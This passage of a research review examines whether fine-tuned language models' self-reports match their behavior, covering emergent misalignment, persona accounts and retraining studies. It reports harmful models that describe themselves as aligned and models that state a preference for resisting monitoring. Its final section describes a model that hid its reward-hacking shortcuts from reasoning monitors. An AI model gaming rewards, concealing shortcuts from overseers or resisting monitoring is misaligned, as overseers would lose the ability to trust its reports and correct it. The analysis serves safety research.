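In another test, each model was given one of its own answers to a harm question and an alternative written by the original Qwen model, and was asked which it would be more likely to produce. The alternative matched the real answer in length and style but was harmless if the real answer was harmful, and vice versa.

The financial model labeled 99% of its harmful answers as its own, the sports model 93% and the medical model 88%. These models labeled about half or fewer of their harmless answers as their own. The insecure-code, security and legal models showed the opposite pattern. The insecure-code model, for example, labeled 97% of its harmless answers as its own and 14% of its harmful ones.

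The paper calls this output recognition, but a model could get these results without recognizing its own outputs. A model that always picked the harmless option would select all of its own harmless answers and none of its harmful ones, which is nearly what the insecure-code model did. The test largely repeats the choice between two AI systems, with sample answers in place of descriptions, so the agreement between the two tests is reassuring but isn't independent evidence.

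Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to predict the harm scores of their answers, either before answering or when shown the answer. All six guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, and they made the same errors when scoring each other's answers. Guesses clustered around the middle of the scale would produce this pattern regardless of any self-knowledge the models had. The coherent and inverted models did not differ noticeably.

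### Self-ratings that rise anyway

The models also rated their own alignment, scored from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The score averages four formats: choosing between the words "aligned" and "misaligned", giving a number, answering on an agreement scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stands for one of the words.

The original model rated its own misalignment at 0.04, while the code, security and legal models rated theirs between 0.28 and 0.41. Yet these models never identified with the misaligned system, so the size of the dissociation depends on the question.

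Similar self-ratings have been interpreted differently. Vaugrante and colleagues found an average self-rating of 0.36 in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and took it as a sign of behavioral self-awareness. Qwen models with nearly the same ratings have what the later paper calls an inverted persona. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4.1 figure averages six pairs of traits and the Qwen figures cover one. In GPT-4.1, though, the more harmful models also rated themselves higher. Models trained on wrong trivia answers scored 0.71 for harm and 0.62 for self-rating, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 for those trained on insecure code.

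Part of the rise in Qwen's score could be noise. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, so fine-tuning that only made the answers more erratic would also raise the score from 0.04. Asking the models to rate themselves on traits unrelated to harm would show how much of the rise is real.

### The Llama replication

The researchers repeated the main tests with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned system | Claimed its own harmful answers | Claimed its own harmless answers |
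|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The same three datasets again produced models that identify with the misaligned system. There are 20 ways to pick three datasets out of six, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence, which suggests that the grouping depends on the training data rather than on chance differences between training runs. But the gap between the groups is smaller than in Qwen. The 57–59% figures mean little, because this version of the test used the worst of ten answers, and the financial, sports and medical models had only six to eight harmless answers left.

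### Can one variable explain the results?

The Qwen results seem to contain crossed pairs, in which one model is more harmful than another but reports less misalignment. The security model was harmful on 97% of questions, compared with at most 93% for the financial, sports and medical models, but it never chose the misaligned system, so it forms a crossed pair with each of those three. The legal model, which was harmful on 92%, forms a crossed pair with one or more of them, including the least harmful.

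The insecure-code model scores lower than these three on both measures, so it forms no crossed pair with them and may just have less of the same signal. Although insecure code is the best-known cause of emergent misalignment, the case against a single variable depends on the security and legal models.

Taken at face value, the crossed pairs rule out one signal with fixed, rising readouts, but the differences in harm are small. The gap between 97% and 93% is 14 questions out of 350. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so random variation in the models' answers probably doesn't explain it. That standard error leaves out variation between training runs, though, and the study trained each model once, with a single random seed. If the security model had been a few points less harmful, one signal could explain all the results, with harm near its maximum in most of the models and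 a higher threshold for self-report.

The Llama results don't clearly show the same crossing. The code, security and legal versions of Llama were less harmful than their Qwen counterparts and rated themselves as more misaligned. The financial, sports and medical versions gave at least one moderately harmful answer to almost every question. The Llama models that identify with the aligned system may simply be the less harmful ones.

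A more serious problem is that worst-of-ten scoring can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gives harmful answers 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and never on the rest, while model B gives harmful answers 30% of the time on every question.

| | Harmful share of all answers | Questions with a harmful answer, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 90% |
| Model B | 30% | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% |

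Model B looks more harmful, although it gives harmful answers less than half as often. If it described its typical behavior as similar to the aligned system's, that would also be correct. If the security model is like model B, its self-report may be fairly accurate and there may be no crossing. Weckauff and colleagues also measured single answers and found lower rates for every model, but their text gives figures only for the worst of ten. The single-answer rates are the right comparison for the self-reports, because the self-report question is about typical behavior.

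Even a solid crossing would not identify the second variable, which could be the kind of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviors, such as deception and discrimination, in 104 combinations of model and training data. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in the shift of at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible rate. So two equally harmful models may be harmful in different ways, and a description of a sexist assistant may fit only one of them.

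### Differences between the datasets

Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning domain determines whether the self-report shifts. However, their grouping also matches the source of the data. All three coherent models were fine-tuned on datasets that Turner and colleagues released together in 2025. The security and legal data came from a different group's study of reasoning models, and the insecure code came from the original work on emergent misalignment. The datasets may differ in length, tone, severity or format as well as topic.

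The datasets also differ in size. Domingues and colleagues list about 12,000 examples for law, 9,000 for security, and 6,000 each for finance and sports. If Weckauff and colleagues used the full sets, they trained the legal model on about twice as many examples as the financial one.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

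Format can also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. These and similar conversions reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

A simple experiment would separate the effect of the training data's topic from that of its source. The group that made the security and legal data also made a dataset of bad medical advice. If a model trained on that dataset identified with the aligned system, the topic could not be what determines the self-report.

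### How robust is emergent misalignment?

In a 2026 position paper, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues doubt the measurements behind the whole phenomenon. When they scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cutoff rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. Unpopular aesthetic preferences produced a misalignment rate of 5.9% and scatological themes 4.5%, so a rate of about 5% doesn't show that harmful training data made a model malicious.

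Insecure code is an especially uncertain case. Models trained on it scored 0.00 on the eight standard questions in Domingues and colleagues' work, although discrimination still rose. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and found that 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was higher, at 4.5–8.0%, for models trained on insecure code requested for teaching, even though this control had stayed aligned in the original research.

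None of this shows that emergent misalignment is an illusion. Rao and colleagues reproduced it and say explicitly that their results don't imply it is absent. Nadaf also found that removing a set of persona-related directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. (Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, which makes the result less impressive.)

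The harm rates in the six-domain study are far above 5%, partly because the study uses questions designed to provoke harmful answers and keeps the most harmful of ten answers. These choices don't make every model look harmful, since the original GPT-4.1 models averaged only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a similar test. The results therefore support the conclusion that fine-tuning made the Qwen models more harmful, but not that the security model is more harmful than the financial one.

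### Why would a harmful model identify with the aligned system?

Weckauff and colleagues start from the persona selection model, an account by researchers at Anthropic in which a language model learns to simulate many characters before it becomes an assistant, and later training strengthens the traits that fit the new examples. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is more likely to be malicious in general, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens malicious traits. A malicious character would also describe itself as malicious, so the coherent models could give correct self-reports without any access to their internal states.

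For the inverted models, the researchers suggest that training strengthened the traits behind harmful acts but not those behind self-description. They support this with a preliminary finding that harm and self-rating correspond to nearly unrelated directions in the models' activations. The proposal fits the results but comes close to restating them, and it doesn't explain why training on legal advice would have this effect when training on medical advice would not.

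Another possibility is that the inverted models don't class their harmful answers as misaligned. A model might treat bad legal advice as ordinary legal advice and honestly call itself aligned. The other tests count against this. If it were true, the models would be unlikely to disown their harmful answers, but the insecure-code model disowned 86% of its own. The inverted models should also give their answers lower harm scores than the coherent models give theirs, but there was no clear difference. However, the scoring test provided a detailed definition of harm, which a model could apply without classing its answers as harmful by default.

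The models may also be matching surface features of their training data. A description of a cautious assistant is a poor match for data full of risky investments and extreme sports, but it could fit bad legal or security advice written in a careful, professional tone. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the recognition test supports a genuine self-report. That argument is weak because the recognition test also asks the model to choose between a cautious text and a harmful one. A better test would use descriptions that have the same tone and differ only in what the assistant does.

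Li and colleagues give a reason to expect uneven effects even without a persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73. This correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer, so single answers are harder to predict. Questions about the model itself may be further from legal and security advice than the harm questions are, but nobody seems to have measured this.

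Finally, the difference may depend on whether the ordinary assistant's identity survives training. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked harmful fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave inconsistent answers and often failed to name their real developer. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described itself correctly unless asked to give the answer as a Python string. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilizes the assistant's character rather than replacing it with a coherent bad one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente similarly propose that models lose some of their ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

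This would explain the insecure-code model well. Its assistant identity is intact, so it gives the assistant's usual self-description. It is unknown whether the same is true of the security and legal models, because Tagade and colleagues did not use those datasets. The explanation fits the coherent models less well. The financial, sports and medical versions of Qwen chose the misaligned AI system almost every time, whereas a model with no stable identity might be expected to waver between the two systems.

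## Models trained to behave differently as different personas

Researchers can fine-tune a model to behave differently in different roles. For example, they can train it to avoid risk as the default assistant but to gamble when the prompt includes a character's name, such as Macbeth. Then, in new conversations that contain no gambles, they ask each persona about its attitude to risk. A model that has only become more inclined to say "risk-seeking" will fail this test, because the right answer depends on the persona.

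Suppose the model gambles on 10% of questions when acting as the assistant and on 90% when acting as Macbeth. If researchers ask each persona how often it gambles, the answers could be wrong in several ways.

| Result | Assistant's estimate | Macbeth's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 90% |
| Each persona gets the other's policy | 90% | 10% |
| Both get the average | 50% | 50% |
| The assistant gets a trait that only Macbeth shows | 90% | 90% |

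The last row is an error only if the assistant still avoids risk. If Macbeth's gambling has spread to the assistant, 90% is correct, so researchers also have to measure each persona's behavior. Asking a character who appeared in no training example helps too. If that character also claims to be a gambler, the model is probably describing every character as a risk-taker.

The prompt should name the persona without describing its policy. Models can evidently describe a policy well when it is in their prompt, so such a description doesn't show what they learned in training. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models with a policy in their prompt wrote self-descriptions of about 500 words. Reading one of these descriptions moved other models toward the writer's behavior almost as much as reading the policy itself (the matching score rose by 0.185, compared with 0.198).

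### A hundred characters in one model

*Self-Interpretability* trained one model to make choices as 100 different characters, each with five random decision weights. Each character always chose between items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. After training on 50 choices by each character, the model had to state each character's weights.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
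|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and those behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights the original model reported and those behind the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The fine-tuned models distinguished 500 preference weights reasonably well. But they could have done so without using the characters' names, because each character faced a different kind of choice. Only Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. To test whether the models link preferences to the right character, Macbeth and Thor would both have to shop for condos, with different weights. If the weights reported for Macbeth matched Thor's choices as closely as Macbeth's own, the model would be confusing the two. The experiment also gave the default assistant no policy of its own, so it couldn't show whether a character's preferences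 affect how the assistant describes itself.

### How far a behavior spreads beyond its persona

Behavior trained into one persona can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. A reward meant for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Yet OpenAI found that the habit grew during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so if the default assistant had described itself as fond of goblins, the description would have been partly accurate. Later training on the model's own outputs may have helped to spread the habit.

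What determines how far a behavior spreads? Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to find out. They combined two small models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong solutions and gaming coding tests. Each model learned one behavior under one system prompt. They then measured how narrowly it had learned the behavior:

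narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from those of the default persona, which has no system prompt. Behaviors learned under more distant personas stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

As expected, cheating spread more widely when the persona taught to cheat was closer to the default. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text as "Playful Mentor" the same way it would by default, and then taught Playful Mentor to game coding tests. Narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step, so the model cheated about as often under other prompts as under Playful Mentor's. They conclude that a shared default persona influences all the others, and that the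 effects of training spread widely when it changes this default.

They also found that they could mostly confine a behavior to its training prompt by penalizing changes to the model's responses under the default prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. This would be useful for building models to test self-report, since one persona would have the trait and the rest mostly would not.

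Zhao and colleagues measured only behavior, but the same formula would work for self-reports. If a behavior stayed within one persona while the self-report spread to every other persona, that would be fairly convincing evidence of a dissociation, because both measurements would come from the same model.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents the account that Weckauff and colleagues used to explain their harmful models. It compares a language model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest predicting the effect of training on an example by asking what sort of character would give the answer in the example.

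*The Persona Selection Model* states this as a process of updating on evidence. The model begins with a range of hypotheses about the assistant's character, and each training example favors the hypotheses that predicted it:

P(character | example) ∝ P(answer | question, character) × P(character)

Suppose a bold character takes the gamble 90% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time, and that the assistant initially has a 10% chance of being bold. Each gamble in the training data multiplies the odds that the assistant is bold by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, then 9:1, then 81:1. After three examples, the assistant is about 99% likely to be bold. Real fine-tuning is more complicated, and Marks and colleagues consider a strictly literal version of this account somewhat too strong for the evidence.

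They don't discuss reports of trained behavior, but their view fairly clearly implies that a network can get these right just by predicting what a character would say. A bold character gambles and also tends to call himself bold. On this account, behavior and self-report agree because they have a common cause, the network's estimate of the character.

It would also explain the generic self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found in released models, since each model would be giving a typical assistant's answer.

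If a model has several personas, training it on examples in which Macbeth speaks should mostly change its estimate of what Macbeth is like, so each persona should report its own policy. It is less clear how much the examples should also change the model's estimate of the assistant. A trait should spread between two personas if the model treats them as variants of one character, but not if it treats them as unrelated. The persona selection model is consistent with either result unless someone measures the relationship between the personas in advance, as Zhao and colleagues did.

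### Quirks, random weights and changes of speaker

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some support to the idea of learning by character. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories about people, half featuring helpful advisers and half dismissive ones. The helpful advisers started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and the dismissive ones started talking about crows. A second version swapped the animals. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful advisers' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' quirk about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive advisers' quirk became the more common one, so the model had learned both quirks and attached each to a type of character.

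However, *Story Imprinting* argues that the results complicate the persona selection model. The training stories were about other people, so they gave no direct evidence about the assistant, and there is no familiar type of person who brings up bees when told not to do something. The paper instead proposes that the model matches patterns in its internal states. On this account, when the trigger appears, the assistant's state resembles that of a helpful adviser, so the assistant shows the same quirk.

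In a related experiment, the advisers' body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never said so and gave good advice either way. Kimi then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the advisers liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which they disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. The model expressed a preference that no character had stated. But choosing a task is behavior as much as self-report, and a model could choose this way without being able to describe its preference.

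The 100 characters with random weights are harder for the persona selection model to explain. Someone who gambles will probably call himself bold, but no stock character strongly likes low ceilings and mildly dislikes natural light. An author could invent such a person and keep track of his tastes, but the persona selection model doesn't explain how a network gets from 50 choices to five roughly correct numbers. Those reports seem to need a more specific mechanism than selecting a stock character.

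The prediction that behavior and self-report agree also assumes that the same character produces both and answers honestly. A malicious character might well deny being malicious. Marks and colleagues describe how a model could deceive people without simulating a liar. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training teaches the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might answer as Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose denial would be sincere, whenever the Olympics come up.

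A similar switch between personas could explain models that act harmfully but identify as aligned. A reckless character would give the bad advice, and the ordinary assistant would answer questions about the model's values. I think this is plausible but suspiciously convenient, since we can explain almost any dissociation if we are free to choose which persona is speaking.

To test it, researchers would need evidence of which character is active when the model describes itself. The self-description alone isn't enough, because personas created by prompts, fine-tuning or steering can look much alike on the surface, as *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas* points out.

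*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations, with the default assistant near one end, that might be used to measure changes of persona. According to Marks and colleagues, steering a model away from that end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. If a harmful model's activations moved toward the assistant end whenever someone asked about its values, it would be more credible that a different persona was answering.

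### A vector that ignores the speaker

Correct attribution also limits what training can have changed inside the network. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to the activations no matter who is speaking. This is a realistic case to consider, since Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector can closely approximate the effect of training on self-reports. Let hₚ be the activations when persona p answers a question about risk, and let w · hₚ be the log-odds that it answers "risk-seeking", where w is a fixed vector. After training, the log-odds are

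w · (hₚ + v) = w · hₚ + w · v

w · v is the same for every persona, so every persona's report shifts by the same amount in log-odds. With invented starting points and w · v = 2, the chance of answering "risk-seeking" changes as follows.

| Persona | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 12% | 50% |
| Macbeth | 50% | 88% |
| Thor, who appears in no training example | 27% | 73% |

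A constant vector can't teach opposite policies either. Suppose the assistant and Macbeth start with the same log-odds of gambling, and equal numbers of examples teach the assistant to play safe and Macbeth to gamble. The vector leaves them with a shared probability q of gambling, so the average log-probability of the desired answers is

½ log(1 − q) + ½ log q

This is highest at q = 0.5, which means that both personas end up gambling half the time. (The failed reward for distinguishing the recipe model from a chef led to a similar stalemate.)

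For both personas to behave as trained, the size or direction of the change from fine-tuning has to depend on which one is speaking. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter can do this, because the amount it adds depends on the input. If both personas initially gamble 50% of the time, and the adapter raises the log-odds of gambling by 2 for Macbeth and lowers them by 2 for the assistant, Macbeth will gamble 88% of the time and the assistant 12%.

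The same switch also has to work when the model is asked about the persona. It probably will if it responds to the name Macbeth. If it responds to some feature found only in the gambles, the model will gamble as Macbeth without reporting it. If it responds to any sign of role-play, the model will also call itself a risk-taker when it plays Thor.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning can change a model in ways that depend on which persona is speaking. They restored a fine-tuned model's original activations at one layer, either in the part of the prompt that sets the persona or in the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same for every persona. Restoring the persona's part of the prompt removed more of the behavior in models where the behavior was narrow, while restoring the shared tokens removed more in models where it had spread. They checked this pattern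 for two behaviors, mentioning goblins and gaming coding tests. Repeating the experiment with self-report questions would show whether self-reports depend on the same parts of the prompt.

Some personas are also easier to tell apart than others, even without fine-tuning. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked it, as each character and as the default assistant, whether it had written them. The characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, but confusion between characters was asymmetric. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. As the default assistant, it claimed the librarian's at 0.89 and the pirate's at 0.05. An assistant that correctly disowns a pirate's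 gambling has therefore passed an easier test than one that disowns a librarian's.

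## Self-descriptions that change without the behavior

In most of the cases so far, training changed a model's behavior, and its self-description did not always change to match. Training can also change the self-description while leaving the behavior mostly the same, which may be worse for safety. If a company retrains a harmful model and the model stops calling itself harmful but still behaves harmfully, someone relying on a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that the retraining worked.

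Self-reports can be false for other reasons (the original Gemma 3 12B sometimes claimed a backdoor it didn't have), so the best evidence comes from models that researchers measured before and after training.

### GPT-4.1 models before and after retraining

The clearest numbers come from a study that mainly found agreement between self-report and behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues made three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) harmful by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained each harmful model on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. Including the three originals, this gave 15 models.

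The six-domain Qwen study later borrowed these tests, so the harm score again keeps only the worst of ten answers to each question, and the self-rating again averages four formats, here for "harmless" against "harmful". Both scores run from 0 to 1. Across the 15 models they correlated at ρ = 0.79. (ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two measures put the models in the same order.)

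Retraining lowered the trivia models' average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but their average harm score fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The mismatch occurred in the two smaller models.

| Trivia model | Harm, before and after retraining | Self-rated harmfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

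In the full-sized model, the self-rating and harm scores fell together. In the mini and nano models, the self-rating fell by 0.33 and 0.46, while harm fell by only about 0.1. Here the self-report changed more than the behavior, whereas Blandfort and Pawar had found self-predictions that lagged behind a change in behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues mention the gap in the smaller models but still conclude that self-reports could help with monitoring if combined with behavioral tests.

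The same study included questions about intentions, such as what the model would prefer when its actions might do harm as a side effect. The harmful nano trivia model chose the harmful option 82% of the time. After retraining, it did so 3% of the time, but its harm score was still 0.60.

### How a high correlation can hide the gap

A rank correlation depends on the order of all 15 models. The three original models are at or near the bottom on both measures, the three harmful trivia models are at or near the top, and the retrained models mostly fall in between, so ρ can stay high even if several retrained models are out of place. The published scores give ρ = 0.41 for the six retrained models alone, although six is too few for a precise estimate. Stated intentions correlated with harm more strongly than self-ratings did, at 0.90, but for the retrained nano model they were even further from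 the behavior than its self-ratings were.

The correlation also compares models with one another, whereas someone who has just retrained a model wants to know whether its self-rating moved about as far as its behavior. In the nano trivia model, the self-rating fell further (ΔS = −0.46) than the behavior score (ΔB = −0.13).

The insecure-code models are harder to interpret. When the researchers retrained the mini version on secure code, its harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.32, while its self-rating rose from 0.24 to 0.31. This difference in direction may well be noise, because the code models often gave random or irrelevant answers, such as coding instructions, and random answers pull a self-rating toward 0.5.

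### What could have produced the gap

A single internal signal could explain why the trivia models' self-ratings fell further than their harm. In the earlier example with two thresholds, lowering the signal s from 4 to 2 cuts the behavior rate by 22 points and the report rate by 46 points. As a model is corrected, it would therefore stop describing itself as harmful well before its harmful behavior ended.

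A pair of models in which the more harmful one rates itself lower would be harder to explain with a single signal, and the nano models seem to include such a pair. After retraining, the trivia version scored 0.60 for harm and rated itself at 0.17, while the code version scored 0.23 and rated itself at 0.31. Both came from the same original model. But the reversed order depends on the code model's self-rating, which random answers may have inflated.

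The harm score itself may also exaggerate the gap, because it keeps the worst of ten answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 50% of the time on every question, and retraining cuts this to 10%. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten falls much less:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If something like this happened in mini and nano, their typical behavior improved a great deal and their self-ratings may have been fairly accurate.

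Vaugrante and colleagues also trained the nano models with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1, compared with 2 for the other sizes, so nano's size may have little to do with why its behavior changed so little. Even at that low rate, retraining moved the self-rating surprisingly far. The mini model was trained at the same rate as the full one and shows a similar gap between self-rating and behavior, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

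### Consciousness claims before harmful training

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still identifying as an AI. They then trained it on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate.

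Claiming to have feelings differs from admitting to being misaligned, so the first round of training must somehow have changed the effect of the second. Perhaps a model trained to talk about an inner life is less likely to give the assistant's stock self-description. In that case, the consciousness training changed how the model produces self-reports and left the harmful tendency as it was. First training a model to deny being conscious should then have a weaker effect, or none.

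The unchanged harm may reflect a ceiling effect. With harmful advice alone, these models already gave a harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions in the worst-of-ten test. If the comparison used those scores, harm had little room to rise. The self-ratings had more room, especially in the medical and sports models.

When the models were trained on consciousness claims after the harmful advice, both harm and self-rated misalignment fell. Training them to deny consciousness reduced harm by about as much, so the claim itself can't have been responsible. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be self-aware did not have the same effect. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both the claims and the denials show an AI reflecting on its own nature, which may strengthen the ordinary assistant persona. This explanation is a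 little awkward because the self-awareness examples also show an AI reflecting on its nature.

### Teaching a description and hoping the behavior follows

Teaching a model to say it is conscious is a poor way to test whether behavior follows self-description, because nobody knows how a conscious model would behave. A self-description that names a specific act is easier to test.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that answers in German, without showing any of the chatbots' answers. When a prompt then asked a model to respond as one of these chatbots, it could often act as described. This worked only when the training data contained many rewordings of each description, and larger models did better. The experiment shows that training on descriptions alone can be enough to change behavior. But the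 descriptions were about named characters, so it doesn't quite show that a model's statements about itself change what it does by default.

The need for rewordings may help to explain why 20 self-descriptions, all with the same answer, did so little for the recipe model.

Later work has found that changing a model's self-description can also change its other statements. According to Weckauff and colleagues, *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), by James Chua and colleagues, found that models trained to claim consciousness also shifted toward preferring autonomy, resisting monitoring and preserving their identity. Greene (2026), in *Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less 'spiritual'*, reports that in small Llama and Gemma models, training that discourages a model from attributing consciousness to itself also seems to make it less willing to attribute minds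 to other things, even where people commonly would. These findings mostly concern what models say. Only a behavioral test could show whether a model that says it dislikes monitoring still cooperates with it fully.

The cleanest experiment would reverse the risky-choice experiment by training a model on many versions of "I like taking risks", with no gambles in the data, and then offering it gambles. The two-threshold example shows what to look for, because training could raise the report rate from 5% to 73% in two different ways.

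| What the training changes | Report rate | Behavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| The shared signal s, from 0 to 4 | 5% → 73% | 27% → 95% |
| Only the report's threshold, from 3 to −1 | 5% → 73% | Stays at 27% |

This training rewards only the statement, so it would reward either change equally. If the gambling didn't change, the training must have worked through the report's readout, but the original model might still have used a shared signal for both the gambling and the report. Varied wording may make the first kind of change more likely, since a habit tied to one sentence is no longer enough. This is only a guess, though it would fit the 2023 result. A description taught to a large model in many forms probably has a better chance of changing the behavior than a fixed reply taught to a small one.

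### Persona prompts

A prompt can also change a self-description without training. In *The Personality Illusion*, researchers told 12 released models to adopt various personalities, then gave them a personality questionnaire and behavioral tasks. A prompt for an agreeable personality strongly raised self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67), although agreeable people tend to conform more.

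The sycophancy task used moral dilemmas with no correct answer. Each model answered a dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers counted how often it switched sides. The prompt can influence the questionnaire more easily than this task. A model told that it is agreeable can take its answers to questions about agreeableness almost directly from the prompt, but it has to infer whether an agreeable character would change its mind about a moral dilemma, and many agreeable people wouldn't.

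This is weaker evidence than a similar result after fine-tuning would be, because the description is in the model's context while it answers. It also covers only one trait and one task. Across all the traits and tasks in the study, without persona prompts, only about 24% of the associations between self-report and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. So self-report and behavior were probably only weakly linked even without the persona prompt.

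*The Personality Illusion* also compares six small base models with versions that their developers had trained as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their ratings varied less between repeated tests. Their behavior may have changed too, but the comparison can't show this because the researchers gave the behavioral tasks only to the trained assistants, leaving no measure of behavior before that training (B₀).

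### Training that acts on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

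Readers could easily mistake the 61% for a fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to that number.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 |

On these assumptions, shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, and unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The model might have kept mentioning most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. The 26% describes features of solutions, not the number of shortcuts, so the table is only a rough guide. Even so, the behavior clearly did not improve along with the reasoning.

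In a comparable Google run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in the other run.

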